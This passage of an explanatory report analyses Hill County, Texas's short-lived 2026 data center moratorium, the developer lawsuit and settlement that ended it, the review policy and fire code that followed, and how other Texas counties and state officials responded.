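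That decision also suggests why count 5 was slightly more promising than count 3. The Texas Constitution requires payment for property that is "damaged" as well as taken, and Boyd left open whether a regulation can damage property without touching it.

### What courts have said about temporary moratoriums

Precedents on moratoriums strongly favored the county. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a six-justice majority that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A regional agency had imposed the halt while it planned how to protect the lake. The landowners argued that losing all use of their lots, even temporarily, always required compensation. Stevens answered that a court has to consider the whole life of the property, and that land recovers its value when a ban ends.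 He also worried that automatic payments would lead officials to rush or abandon their planning.

Stevens wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". Hill County's pause could have lasted a year at most.

RCM Hill could have tried to distinguish the Tahoe case from its own. The Tahoe owners had not pursued the Penn Central test on appeal, so the Supreme Court never applied it to them. Buyers of lots around the lake typically waited 25 years to build, which made a 32-month delay less serious, whereas RCM Hill faced deadlines in July. The Tahoe agency also had clear authority to plan land use, while Hill County had no zoning plan to write. These are fair points that might have kept the claim going for a while, but a 23-day pause still doesn't look much like a taking.

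The closest Texas precedent was even worse for the company. In *Sheffield Development Company, Inc. v. City of Glenn Heights* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Nathan Hecht, that a 15-month moratorium was not a taking, even though the city had treated the developer badly.

Sheffield had agreed to buy 194 acres south of Dallas for $600 an acre. Before completing the purchase, the company met with city officials to explain its plans and check that no zoning changes were coming. The officials were already discussing a moratorium but didn't tell Sheffield, in case it filed its plans in time to lock in the old rules. They adopted the moratorium within weeks of the sale. The city's consultant took less than a month to finish the study that supposedly justified the moratorium, but the city kept extending the moratorium anyway. It then rezoned the land for fewer houses,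 which a jury found had halved the land's value.

An appeals court in Waco ruled that both the moratorium and the rezoning were takings. The Texas Supreme Court reversed on both. Hecht called the city's conduct "troubling" but found that the moratorium had served a legitimate purpose, since the city had used the time to rezone other land. He also found that Sheffield had failed to prove what the delay had cost it apart from the rezoning.

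The opinion would also have hurt RCM Hill because Hecht described Sheffield's investment as "minimal" compared with the cost of full development, and RCM Hill's was too. Hecht's refusal to treat one official's motives as the city's would have made the recorded remarks from the May 12 meeting less useful for the takings claim.

But Sheffield did not rule out RCM Hill's claim. Hecht allowed that a delay could be a taking if it were longer, less justified or aimed more at one person. RCM Hill could also try to use Batch Zero to show how much the delay cost it. And Glenn Heights, unlike Hill County, had the power to zone.

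### Three further obstacles

RCM Hill had contracts to buy the land but did not own it. According to Boyd, a company suing over a taking in Texas needs a vested ownership interest in the property. A signed purchase contract gives the buyer legal rights, so a judge might have accepted it as property. The harder question was whether the county had taken the contracts or only made them less profitable. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate it. RCM Hill's claim that its Batch Zero eligibility was property looks weaker still, since the company was only eligible to be considered for grid capacity.

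If RCM Hill could sue, the four landowners might also have had a claim, but the county should not have to pay twice for the same loss. After the suit, K&L Gates advised investors to state in their contracts which party owns any claim for government compensation.

The company had also never asked for a waiver. Courts usually want a final decision on a particular property before they consider a takings claim, because they can't tell how much a rule restricts the property until officials have applied it. RCM Hill argued that it did not have to seek a waiver from a void order, especially one with such vague standards. Its demand for repeal did not take the place of a waiver request, because the county might have kept the moratorium and still exempted Aquila.

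Before suing, a developer does not have to make a request that is certain to fail. Brassell had said he was telling developers that the county did not want them, but he had only one of five votes. The developer in the Houston case spent most of a year trying to get a permit before it sued, while RCM Hill waited 15 days. A judge could easily have found the takings claims premature and still decided whether the county had the power to adopt the pause.

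The last obstacle to RCM Hill's takings claim was its own best argument, that the order was void from the start. If it was, the county may not have taken anything. Takings law normally applies to things the government may do as long as it pays compensation. Boyd, quoting the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote that if an act serves no valid public purpose, "[n]o amount of compensation can authorize such action", and the remedy is to strike the act down.

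RCM Hill replied that it had suffered a taking even though the county had acted without authority. This is reasonable because an illegal order can scare off lenders as much as a legal one. The county could also lack authority and still have a public purpose, which here was to study water and roads. Hecht was similarly willing to treat an illegitimate purpose as a public one. No Texas decision clearly settles how this reasoning would apply to a county with no power to regulate land use.

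The company's argument that the pause was illegal weakened its argument that the pause caused a loss. The more obviously illegal the pause was, the sooner a judge was likely to suspend it, and the less time it would have had to cause a loss.

### The county's word

The most sympathetic part of RCM Hill's case was that it had asked about the rules first and, it said, invested in reliance on Brassell's letter. A business that does this has good reason to feel mistreated when officials then change the rules by an order they think is probably illegal.

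The letter would have been useful evidence that the company's expectations were reasonable. But even an express promise not to change the rules might not have helped, since Hecht noted that such a promise from city officials about zoning would not have bound the city. RCM Hill also did not give the letter's date in its complaint, so it is hard to tell how much of the nearly $1 million the company spent after receiving the letter.

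### Reactions, and the pressure to give in

Two days after the filing, Brassell told Lakelander that he could not comment on pending litigation. At the June 4 meeting, residents again urged the commissioners to stand firm.

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen sided with the residents. In *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County*, the group's Texas director, Adrian Shelley, called the suit a "bullying tactic" and blamed state leaders for leaving counties to fend for themselves. He wanted the state to regulate data centers or let local governments do it. Otherwise, he said, counties would have to choose between protecting their way of life and avoiding "potentially bankrupting lawsuits".

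The criticism is partly fair. RCM Hill named an enormous figure without explaining it and sought damages from three individuals while admitting that they might be immune. But it had warned the county before suing, and it was very probably right that the pause was illegal, so it had reason to sue even without a bad motive. Shelley's complaint about the state is more convincing. The suit was so threatening largely because Texas had given the county no lawful way to do what its residents wanted.

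County leaders said they repealed the pause to protect taxpayers from liability, KERA News reported. That was sensible even if the damages claim was weak. A $100 million judgment would have come to about $2,500 per resident, and even a 2 percent chance of one is an expected cost of $2 million. The county would also have had to pay for its defense and, if it lost on a federal claim, might have had to pay RCM Hill's lawyers too.

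Even if the county had persuaded a judge that it owed no damages, it could still have lost the moratorium, because its own attorney agreed with the other side that it lacked the power to impose one. The county would have been spending public money to defend an order that a court was unlikely to uphold.

Delay could also have strengthened the weak claim. In early June, the loss of Aquila's place in the power queue was only a prediction. If the pause had still been in force on July 10, when developers' documents were due, RCM Hill might have been able to show a judge that Aquila had lost its place and that financing had failed, and on what date.

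## Repeal, settlement and the review policy that replaced the pause

The commissioners court held a special meeting on June 4, 2026, eight days after RCM Hill sued. After public comments, the court went into closed session for legal advice, then returned and voted 5-0 to repeal the pause.

Lakelander reported that fear of liability was the main reason, but that Holcomb also thought the county had achieved "some of our goals", given the other items on the agenda. The court then approved a checklist for developers, a search for engineering firms and a proclamation on industrial construction, but postponed a decision on fire standards.

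Members of the grassroots movement against the projects had proposed the checklist, and residents brought a draft of the proclamation. The proclamation mostly restates existing law. It lists the county's powers over roads, drainage, floodplains and the division of land, and directs developers to contact county departments early.

Brassell still called the moratorium a success. He said the checklist had a firmer legal basis because its authority came from several state statutes (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

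### How the lawsuit ended

The repeal did not end the suit. On June 9, Holmes told the public that county officials had hoped for a quick dismissal but that RCM Hill had not indicated it would drop the case, The Lakelander reported.

RCM Hill could still seek compensation, but there was no longer a pause for a judge to strike down. RCM Hill's legal fees had also become harder to recover. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2001 that a plaintiff generally can't collect fees when the defendant gives in before a judge rules. To recover them under federal law, it would probably have had to win one of its weaker claims.

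The company withdrew the suit in July, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 for the company's attorney fees. KXXV's report on the settlement mentions no payment for the land contracts or for lost investors.

The $100,000 payment was a thousandth of the liability RCM Hill had named and about a tenth of what it said it had spent on Project Aquila. The payment cost the county about $2.50 per resident, not including anything the county spent on its own defense. According to The Lakelander, the county's general fund spent $10.7 million in the first six months of the fiscal year, so the payment equaled less than two days of ordinary spending.

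Brassell told KXXV that the lawsuit "still feels like a loss in many ways", but that the county had drawn state and national attention to the problem. Linda Polley (spelled "Pauley" by the station) thought the county could have avoided the suit by following Van Zandt County's February moratorium on green energy projects. That is doubtful, because copying another county's order would not have given Hill County the power to impose a moratorium.

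### Brassell's claim about hidden projects

On the day of the repeal, Brassell said that some developers who were "maybe not the most honest" had left the county during the pause, and that the county had used the time to learn about projects it had not known of. In July he credited the lawsuit with having "flushed out multiple projects".

There is good evidence that the dispute revealed projects. Companies began calling Brassell once the moratorium appeared on the court's agenda. Abbott Land Holdings asked for a waiver. RCM Hill's complaint made public the size, land price and power demand of a campus that Brassell had not mentioned in February. The threat of a pause prompted some of these disclosures before the county adopted one.

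It is harder to check whether the pause drove developers away, because Brassell did not name those who left or say how many there were. They may have had other reasons, such as a landowner who would not sell or the $50,000 per megawatt that ERCOT required from many projects in July. A 23-day pause would also be a weak reason to abandon a good site, unless the developer expected more trouble from the county later. Provident withdrew from its Hillsboro site, but the pause never applied there.

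### What the review policy requires

Hill County's Major Industrial Development Review Policy covers data centers, battery energy storage systems, power plants, renewable energy projects and other large developments. The June 4 version required developers to submit a complete review package before asking the county for a tax abatement, a road use agreement, a subdivision approval or any other discretionary action.

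The checklist has 13 parts. The table gives examples of questions each part could help answer in Hill County, not the checklist's own wording.

| Part | A local question it could help answer |
| --- | --- |
| Project ownership | Who is behind a company with an uninformative name? |
| Site plans | How many acres and buildings does the developer plan? |
| Road impacts | Which county roads would carry the construction trucks? |
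| Water use | How much would the site pump from wells in a drought? |
| Wastewater disposal | Where would salty water from cooling towers go? |
| Drainage | Would more runoff reach neighboring farms? |
| Electrical infrastructure | Would the site use the grid, its own plant or both? |
| Air emissions | How much nitrogen oxide would turbines and generators emit? |
| Noise and lighting | How loud would the site be at the nearest home at night? |
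| Environmental studies | Are there wetlands or other sensitive areas on the land? |
| Hazardous materials | How many batteries and how much diesel would be on site? |
| Emergency planning | Which fire department would respond, and with what equipment? |
| Economic impacts | What would the taxable value be, and how many jobs would last? |

Developers also have to provide technical studies of the effects on roads, groundwater, emergency services, flood risk, neighboring properties and public infrastructure. These cover all four subjects that the moratorium order listed for study, but developers pay for the studies, and the county receives them one project at a time. Several campuses could each have a tolerable effect on the same aquifer but together lower it too far, so the county would need its own study of the combined effect.

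The court added some requirements on June 4 after hearing from residents. Developers would have to estimate their water use during construction, which can differ from what a finished campus needs. They would also have to submit an evacuation plan with their hazardous materials plan.

The policy also added public notice, through signs near the site and notices in newspapers. KERA News described notices to nearby residents and local media. This should help people like John Gerik, who had to piece together what was planned around his home from a broker's talks with his neighbors. But notice may still come late, because a developer could sign contracts for land before the county knows about a project. RCM Hill signed contracts for all four of its tracts, apparently before the county knew about its project.

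The county has few ways to check a developer's figures itself, so it plans to use outside engineers. The developer puts money in an escrow account, which the county uses to pay the engineers. The court voted on June 4 to request proposals from firms.

The engineers' findings are advisory. If the engineers concluded that a campus would lower the water level in neighbors' wells, the commissioners could rely on that finding or disregard it when deciding whether to grant a tax abatement. The finding would not by itself stop construction.

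### The narrower text of June 30

The county soon cut back the policy. The amended text, filed on June 30, reaches far fewer developers than the version of June 4.

| | June 4 text | Amended text, filed June 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects covered | Any that the county judged likely to have substantial impacts | Those whose developers ask the county for an agreement |
| Escrow | $150,000 | No sum named |
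| A developer that asks for no agreement | Covered if the county expected substantial impacts | Only has to meet duties already in state law |

The first version of the review policy had some of the moratorium's legal weakness. A county needs legal authority to impose a compulsory charge, just as it does to impose a pause. Brassell was right that state statutes give counties authority over roads, drainage and subdivisions, but it is hard to find in those powers a right to demand an economic study from every large project or to charge each one $150,000.

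The June 4 text may also have conflicted with the 30-day limit on plat decisions, because a county probably can't extend that limit by requiring studies of noise and jobs first.

Within a week, K&L Gates raised the question of the county's authority in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026). The firm described the policy as a "front-end screening and information-forcing mechanism" that could affect a project's timing and cost without formally blocking it. It added that the repeal appeared to validate RCM Hill's argument about county powers. The repeal is weak evidence for that argument, because a county facing a $100 million threat might give up even a lawful order. The Texas decisions on county powers are much stronger evidence.

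The amended text is easier to defend because a county does not have to grant anyone a tax abatement, so it can reasonably ask for information before considering one. A developer that dislikes the conditions can withdraw its request.

Dropping the fixed $150,000 escrow also makes sense. At an illustrative $200 an hour, it would pay for 750 hours of engineering work, which could be far too much for a small battery site and too little for a campus with its own power plant. Without a stated sum, the county can match the deposit to the project, but a developer can't tell in advance what the review will cost, and the two sides may argue about it.

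### Did the settlement require the change?

The link between the amendment and the settlement is only an inference from their timing. RCM Hill dropped its suit within weeks of the amendment, but KXXV's report on the settlement does not mention the review policy.

RCM Hill had a practical reason to want the change. Developers using one route into Batch Zero had to attest by July 10 that they had any discretionary approvals they needed. Under the June 4 text, the county could have asked for a review if it decided that Aquila was likely to have substantial impacts. It was debatable whether an advisory review counted as an approval, but a lender or ERCOT might have raised the question. The amended text removed most of that doubt ten days before the deadline.

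But the county had its own reasons to narrow the policy. RCM Hill's case was still open in June, and the company could have tried to amend its complaint to challenge the checklist too. Another developer could have sued on the same ground. Based on Holmes's reasoning about the moratorium, a careful lawyer would also have recommended the change without any demand from RCM Hill.

### A developer that wants a tax abatement

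Suppose a developer plans a $400 million data center outside city limits and asks the county for a 32 percent abatement, worth about $5.1 million over ten years at the tax rate assumed earlier.

The county would first have to replace its abatement guidelines. The Lakelander's *hill county commissioners act on data center concerns* (2026) reported that the county rescinded them on April 24.

With guidelines in place, requesting a tax abatement would bring the developer under the review policy. The developer would complete the policy's 13 parts, notify neighbors and pay for the engineers. If the county asked for the same $150,000 as in the June 4 text, the review would cost about 3 percent of the tax the developer hoped to save, so it would be worth paying for if the abatement was likely.

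The commissioners would then have the engineers' findings while they negotiated. They could refuse the abatement, or offer it on condition that the developer used dry cooling, kept the noise at nearby homes below a set level and repaired the roads. Those terms would bind the developer if it signed. The usual reinvestment zone and public hearings would still have to come before a final vote.

The county would have influence over a developer only as long as the developer wanted an abatement. Nexus left its abatement talks in April and kept building, and the amended policy would not have prevented that.

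### A developer that wants nothing from the county

The same developer might instead be willing to pay its full taxes. It might buy whole tracts, so it would not divide any land into lots. Its site might be outside the floodplain and on a state highway, and it might have its own water supply.

The amended policy would not require this developer to submit a checklist, fund a review or notify neighbors. The developer would still have to follow existing laws, such as septic rules, and get any permits required by the state or the groundwater district. The county might not learn of the project until a neighbor noticed construction.

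If its trucks used county roads, the developer would also have to obey the county's load limits and could need a bond for overweight loads, but it would not have to sign a road use agreement. Asking for an agreement would bring the developer under the review policy, so the policy gives developers a small incentive to avoid an agreement that the county wants them to sign.

A developer might volunteer for the review anyway, because a lender wants the road question settled or because a public fight would cost more. KXXV reported that an unnamed company was considering a site outside Hillsboro in November. That company could face this choice, and its decision would depend largely on whether it wanted a tax abatement.

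### The fire code and the volunteer departments

A fire code would cover developers that the review policy does not, because even a company that does not ask for a tax break would need a permit. The county could use the code to make data centers safer, but not to block one that complied.

On June 4 the commissioners considered adopting national fire safety standards. Greg Brown, president of Emergency Services District 1, opposed the idea. The district helps fund volunteer fire departments, and Brown said the standards could also impose requirements on the departments themselves, including expensive equipment, training and physical fitness tests. He said insurance costs could double or triple.

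Some departments depend on older volunteers who might not meet a fitness requirement. "You're going to lose probably five fire departments in the first six months," Brown said, according to Lakelander. He did not explain how he arrived at five. Even one closure would be a poor result for a rule meant to improve fire protection, particularly if homes far from any data center lost their nearest fire truck.

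The court postponed the decision and turned to international model codes, which it could amend for local conditions. Brassell said these focus more on new development than on fire departments, which would avoid much of Brown's objection. He had been talking with officials in Johnson and Ellis counties, who were preparing similar codes.

The county would need someone to inspect buildings and enforce a code, and it was working to hire its own fire marshal. Brassell said the state fire marshal's office was prepared to help. The commissioners discussed the post again on June 23. Melissa Awtry, who attended, told KXXV that sending a dozen volunteers to a data center fire would be "like trying to fight a fire with a garden hose". The Abbott fire department had also told the station that it lacked the resources for a fire at a large data center.

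Meanwhile, Brown and the treasurer, Chad Wilson, resigned from the emergency services district, saying they had faced harassment and false accusations. The vice president, Jimmy Johnson, had resigned the previous Thursday. KXXV did not connect the resignations to the argument over fire standards.

Only two members remained, too few for the board to act legally. The district pays fire departments for each run, but the board has to approve the payments, so the departments that Brown had wanted to protect risked going unpaid until the commissioners court found new board members.

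### Refusing tax abatements

The county could also refuse tax abatements. In July, the solar developer Gransolar withdrew its request for one, and one resident thanked the commissioners for having "stood their ground". The withdrawal saved the county from giving up tax revenue, but Gransolar may still build the project.

Refusing abatements also has a drawback, because the county has used them to get road agreements. On June 9, the court accepted $50,000 from 3W Solar to improve a county road under such an agreement. Holcomb, who had voted against 3W Solar's abatement, told the meeting that the company had done a good job with the roads and had upgraded a second one, The Lakelander reported. Hawkins had described a worse experience with another company in 2023, so the results seem to depend on the company and on how carefully the county writes the contract.

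### Hillsboro's zoning rules

Hillsboro can zone land, which the county cannot, but the city's ordinances did not mention data centers. Richard Reinhardt, who works for the city, told the planning and zoning commission in May that this made it hard for the city to refuse one, according to KXXV's *hillsboro looks to redefine data center zoning as neighbors raise concerns*. If an ordinance allows heavy industry on a site and has no separate category for data centers, a developer can argue that a data center is an industrial use.

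City staff had drafted a definition of a data center and some extra restrictions. Residents wanted the restrictions to be more specific, and one asked why they left out effects on the community and the environment. The commission sent the definition back to staff and asked for more parameters. A city needs a workable definition before it can apply special rules, because a developer could otherwise dispute whether its building is a data center.

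By early summer, the City of Hillsboro planned to evaluate a separate zoning class for data centers and to send officials to see some in operation. In late July, Belefanti reported that the city was considering a specific use permit that would require developers to have a development agreement with the city. The permit would let the council judge each project individually, even on land already zoned for industry. It would also be a discretionary approval of the kind ERCOT asks about.

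By August, Provident no longer had its land under contract, KXXV later reported, so new rules would mainly affect the next company that wanted to build in the city. Hillsboro's development corporation can already decline to sell its 300 acres to a data center developer, so zoning matters more for private land.

New zoning rules in Hillsboro would not apply to the site that became publicly known in November, because it is outside the city limits. The city would have influence there mainly if the site needed city water.

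### Hawkins's resignation

On June 4, the court accepted the resignation of Hawkins, who had held the Precinct 3 seat since winning it in 2016. A county judge usually appoints a replacement, but Brassell said the process was different in an election year. The precinct's party chairs could choose candidates for the November 2026 ballot, Lakelander reported.

Lake's successor, Allan Awtrey, was due to take office in the new year, which should give the court new members in place of the two who voted against the moratorium. The new members will help decide whether to adopt new abatement guidelines and a fire code, and how much weight to give the engineers' findings when a developer asks for an agreement.

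## What other Texas counties and the state did

Hill County's projects were a small part of a statewide boom. *Eight data centers threaten to transform this small Texas county* (Martinez, 2026) reports The Texas Tribune's count of at least 248 planned data centers in the state, compared with 335 existing ones. Nearly half of the planned data centers would be in unincorporated areas, where only 12 percent of the existing ones are. If developers built them all, the number outside city limits would rise from about 40 to perhaps 160, while the number inside would grow by less than half.

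The count leaves out hundreds of projects at earlier stages, and some of the 248 will never open.

MultiState, a company that tracks legislation, found that local governments in Texas had considered at least 100 data center measures since July 2025. Most either set rules for new data centers or expressed disapproval of how fast they were spreading, and few counties tried to stop construction.

| County | What it did in 2026 | Latest known result |
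| --- | --- | --- |
| Hood | Rejected a moratorium on February 10 and 24, then tightened its development rules | Developers sued; a judge dismissed one suit, which is on appeal |
| Van Zandt | Paused solar, wind and battery projects on February 11 | Uncertain |
| Hays | Shelved a short pause in February, then put off some approvals from June 23 | Due to end December 31 |
| Hill | Paused data centers, power plants and large batteries on May 12 | Repealed June 4 |
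| Tom Green | Dropped a planned moratorium after the Hill County lawsuit | No moratorium |
| Austin | Paused AI data centers and battery storage in July | Uncertain |

### Hood County's two votes

Hood County had a better legal argument for a moratorium than Hill County did, but its commissioners voted against one. A 1999 state law gives the county special powers over development in order to protect Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. Under that law, the county requires developers to submit concept plans for approval. Commissioner Dave Eagle, a lawyer, argued that the law also allowed a six-month moratorium on industrial projects.

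The draft order would have both amended the county's development rules to authorize moratoriums and imposed one, according to Hood County (2026). A county can't give itself a new power by amending its own rules, so the moratorium would have been legal only if the 1999 law already granted that power.

On February 10, after commissioners had heard hours of testimony, the county attorney, Matt Mills, read a letter from State Senator Paul Bettencourt and State Representative Jared Patterson. The two Republicans had asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate any county that adopted a moratorium. The court then rejected the proposal 3-2, with Eagle and Nannette Samuelson voting for it.

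The proposal might well have failed even without Bettencourt's letter, though the Star-Telegram headline *Hood County’s proposed moratorium on data centers squashed by Texas senator* credits him with stopping it. Mills told commissioners that a moratorium was "not what the law allows you to do". The Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm had given similar advice, Texas Scorecard reported. The same three members voted no again two weeks later, after they had had time to consider the letter. At that second meeting they decided to ask Paxton whether the county had the power to impose a moratorium, KERA News (2026) reported.

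In March the commissioners unanimously tightened their rules, requiring developers to disclose more about water, energy and drainage. They also cut the share of a site that buildings and pavement could cover from 50 percent to 10 percent. On a site the size of Fort Spunky, a proposed 862-acre campus, the limit would fall from 431 acres to 86. Matt Long, who helped write the rules, said they were meant to be strict "so none of them come". Developers could quote that remark in court, as RCM Hill quoted Hill County's officials.

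Hood County, which had not adopted a moratorium, also voted 3-2 to revoke its approval of Fort Spunky's concept plan after a local utility refused to supply the water. The developer, Pacifico Energy, sued the county about three weeks later for at least $250,000.

### The ruling on automatic approval

A second lawsuit concerned Project Red and Project Yellow, two proposed campuses covering 677 acres beside existing power plants. Commissioners had twice delayed a vote on them. The developers, National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital, argued that state law gave the county 30 days to decide on a development plan. They said the projects were already approved because the county had missed that deadline.

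The county replied that a concept plan was not a "development plan" under the statute, so the 30-day clock had never started. The statute's definition covers plats, site plans, general plans and "land development" applications, among others. In July, District Judge Bryan Bufkin sided with the county and dismissed the suit, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*. He dismissed it with prejudice, so the developers can't file the same claims again.

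The judge decided that the county's silence did not count as approval. The judge did not decide that the county could reject the projects for any reason it liked, so KTTZ overstated the ruling when it described it as giving the county "broader authority" to review data centers. Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* more accurately calls the ruling mainly one about procedure and the meaning of a statute. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other Texas courts.

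The developers have appealed to the Second Court of Appeals. They have a reasonable argument, because a concept plan sounds much like a land development application. Their claim that the two campuses would create 60,000 jobs is harder to believe, because Hood County has 62,000 people and another proposal there forecast a permanent workforce of 220.

In an April letter, Ryan Hughes, whose company is developing the Comanche Circle campus, argued that Hood County had no power to require concept plans at all. That argument is a larger threat to the county because, if a court agreed, the county would lose the review process that Bufkin's ruling protected.

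A victory for Hood County would do little for Hill County, which has no concept plans to review and no special law like Hood's. But Hood's moratorium could come back. County Judge Ron Massingill, who voted against it twice, did not seek reelection. Mark Lowery, who ran unopposed to replace him, calls himself "a solid no" on data centers. His vote would be enough to reverse the result if the other votes stayed the same.

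### Hays County's narrower pause

Hays County, southwest of Austin, first planned a 30-day moratorium on permits for data centers and other large industrial water users. County Judge Ruben Becerra shelved it in February after commissioners questioned its legality, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *Becerra tables water usage moratorium amid pushback from Commissioners* (2026). Bettencourt's letter was one reason. GovTech reported that Chase Young, an assistant district attorney, told the court, "if we close at 3 p.m., we'd be sued by 4 p.m." Lawyers also advised that calling the measure a "pause" probably wouldn't help (Weilbacher, 2026).

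Hays County tried again on June 23, less than three weeks after Hill County's repeal, and this time its commissioners court adopted an "emergency water protection review period" for the rest of the year. The court also created a review board of residents and two commissioners to study projects and make recommendations. Hays Free Press' *Hays County Commissioners Court approves emergency water protection review period* (2026) gives the vote as 6-0, though a commissioners court has only five members.

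The new measure only postpones the county's discretionary approvals for projects above certain limits and does not forbid construction. One limit is 25,000 gallons of water a day, which a data center with a cooling tower would reach at about 2 MW. Another is an electrical load of 5 MW, which also covers data centers that use little water. These limits match residents' concerns better than the 1,000-square-foot limit in Hill County's order.

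Young now saw only a "small exposure" to lawsuits and thought the county could defend itself. The difference makes sense, because a county that is allowed to refuse an approval has a much better case for delaying it. But the measure can't stop developers that need no such approval, including many outside Texas cities.

The review period could still have caused developers trouble with ERCOT, the power grid operator. It began 17 days before ERCOT's July 10 deadline, and one route into Batch Zero required developers to swear that they held all the necessary approvals. A developer that needed one of the delayed approvals could not have done so.

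### After Hill County's repeal

MultiState reports that Tom Green County, in West Texas, dropped its own moratorium plan because of the lawsuit against Hill County. In Angelina County, in East Texas, County Judge Keith Wright told residents worried about a data center that the commissioners court had "no authority to do a moratorium". He said the legislature had limited counties "on purpose", according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. The commissioners court advised residents to contact their legislators.

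Other counties asked the state for help, as Hill County had in April. Milam County passed a resolution calling for stricter statewide standards on data centers and solar plants. Brazoria County, south of Houston, considered one that called for impact studies and more local authority, according to KPRC's *Is Brazoria County anti-data center?* (2026). Such resolutions carry almost no legal risk, but they don't stop any projects.

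Austin County adopted a moratorium on new AI data centers and battery storage in July, even though Hill County had already been sued and backed down. The county has about 30,000 people and is west of Houston; it does not contain the city of Austin. Its legal position looks no better than Hill County's, unless it has a special law like Hood County's. It may have fewer developers with enough money at stake to sue.

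### What Hill County was first to do

Hill County appears to have been the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium on data centers, though at least one other county had already paused other kinds of development.

Three months earlier, on February 11, commissioners in Van Zandt County, east of Dallas, voted unanimously to halt all "green energy" projects not yet operating, including solar, wind and battery storage. The halt affected nine battery sites and seven solar projects, according to KTBB's *Lithium storage on hold* (2026). Nothing in the accounts of the order suggests that it covered data centers.

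Van Zandt tied its pause to an investigation Paxton had already opened into Chinese-made parts in Texas energy projects, particularly batteries from the company CATL. Companies had to show that the parts in their battery sites did not come from countries including China, Iran and North Korea, the Star-Telegram reported. Residents also worried about fire. At one site, the county's fire marshal and district attorney had sought a restraining order after tests raised concerns about batteries overheating.

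Commissioner Cliff Williams said the pause relied on existing laws, including health and safety codes, fire standards and the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act. "Some folks have said there's nothing you can do," he told the meeting. "We beg to differ." This justification was more specific than Hill County's and might support action against a particular unsafe battery site, but it is much weaker support for stopping every wind and solar farm in the county. The Infrastructure Protection Act, for example, doesn't regulate construction; it restricts contracts that give companies tied to certain foreign governments access to critical infrastructure.

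It is unclear whether the pause, which Linda Polley held up as a model for Hill County, is still in force.

Franklin County had adopted and rescinded a moratorium on solar farms by February 2023, The Texas Tribune reported. Texas Scorecard called Van Zandt's later pause "the first of its kind", and it may have been the first to cover batteries and wind as well as solar. Hood County may have acted before either of them. Its county clerk, Christine Leftwich, told commissioners that the county had voted in 1999 on a moratorium on residential construction, according to Star-Telegram's *Hood County gives conditional OK to data center but will consider moratorium*. Her statement, as reported, doesn't make clear whether the measure passed.

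Hill County's order followed Van Zandt County's in covering power plants and large batteries as well as data centers. San Marcos banned new data centers through its zoning rules in June, the first Texas city to do so.

### The argument over local control

Bettencourt chairs the Senate Committee on Local Government. He and Patterson gave the February letter the subject line "Proposed Illegal County Moratorium on Development" and made two legal arguments in it. One was that counties have only the powers that the constitution or a statute gives them. This is correct, and the lack of such a power was the main problem with Hill County's order.

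The other argument was weaker. According to the Dallas Observer, Bettencourt wrote that a county moratorium was "not permissible under HB 2559", the 2025 law that Patterson wrote and Bettencourt sponsored in the Senate. But that law restricts cities, so a county can't break it. The lawmakers made a stronger argument when they said they would have included counties in the law if counties had the power to adopt moratoriums.

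On policy, Bettencourt argued that Texas could not let counties block growth with "a crazy patchwork quilt" of rules. Texas Policy Research, which favors limited government, agrees. It says that companies making multibillion-dollar investments need predictable rules and that neighbors can already sue over nuisance or trespass.

Predictable rules benefit developers, but Texas already has a patchwork because its cities write their own. El Paso requires data centers to be at least 300 feet from homes, Forney requires 1,000 feet, and San Marcos doesn't allow new ones. Stricter city rules give developers another reason to build outside city limits. Nuisance suits are a poor substitute for rules made in advance, because neighbors usually can't win one until a data center is already bothering them.

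Besides objecting to the counties' actions, Bettencourt promised to challenge the San Marcos ban, according to *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026). It would be harder to win by arguing that a city lacked authority than that a county did, because Texas cities have zoning power.

Some legislators sided with the counties. State Representative Shelby Slawson argued that Hood County did have special authority under its 1999 law, according to Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?*. Rita Beving of the advocacy group Public Citizen said local officials were stepping into "a regulatory void created by the Texas Legislature". She said lawmakers should get out of the way if they would not help.

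### What Paxton did

Bettencourt wanted Paxton to investigate counties with moratoriums, but Van Zandt County had based its moratorium on one of Paxton's own investigations. There is no report of Paxton suing any county over a moratorium, but a developer did sue Hill County.

Two counties asked him in late February to settle the legal question. Hood County wanted to know whether its special law allowed a moratorium. The attorney for Delta County, in northeast Texas, asked more broadly whether a county could pause energy projects and data centers, according to *Beware of Non-Ag Development* (2026), a letter to the editor in The Fayette County Record. Delta County had not received an answer when the letter was published.

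On August 11, Hood County was still waiting for Attorney General Paxton to answer its request. Texas attorneys general normally have 180 days to answer such requests, which would have put the deadline in late August, but they can take longer if they give notice. Also on August 11, Love (2026) reported in *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* that data center executives and political committees had given at least $448,000 to Paxton's U.S. Senate campaign.

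The donations don't show that Paxton delayed the opinions as a favor. An answer against the counties would have pleased the industry, and his office's 2023 opinion on solar farms suggested he would give one. But that answer would also have angered rural voters during his campaign, which is at least as good a reason to wait. On August 24 he released a four-point plan on data centers as a candidate, and Democrats questioned his motives (Barker, 2026, *Paxton rolls out data center plan; Talarico questions his motives*).

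### The governor's changing position

Governor Abbott was still promoting data center construction when Hill County voted in May. Within a month, he was calling for tighter regulation of the industry.

On June 10, six days after the repeal, Governor Greg Abbott proposed new state rules for the 2027 session and told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. He did not propose more power for local governments (Martinez, 2026, *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*). On June 30 he went further and called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods (Ardary, 2026, *Abbott wants to prohibit building of data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods*). He made this promise at a campaign stop, and it was not yet policy.

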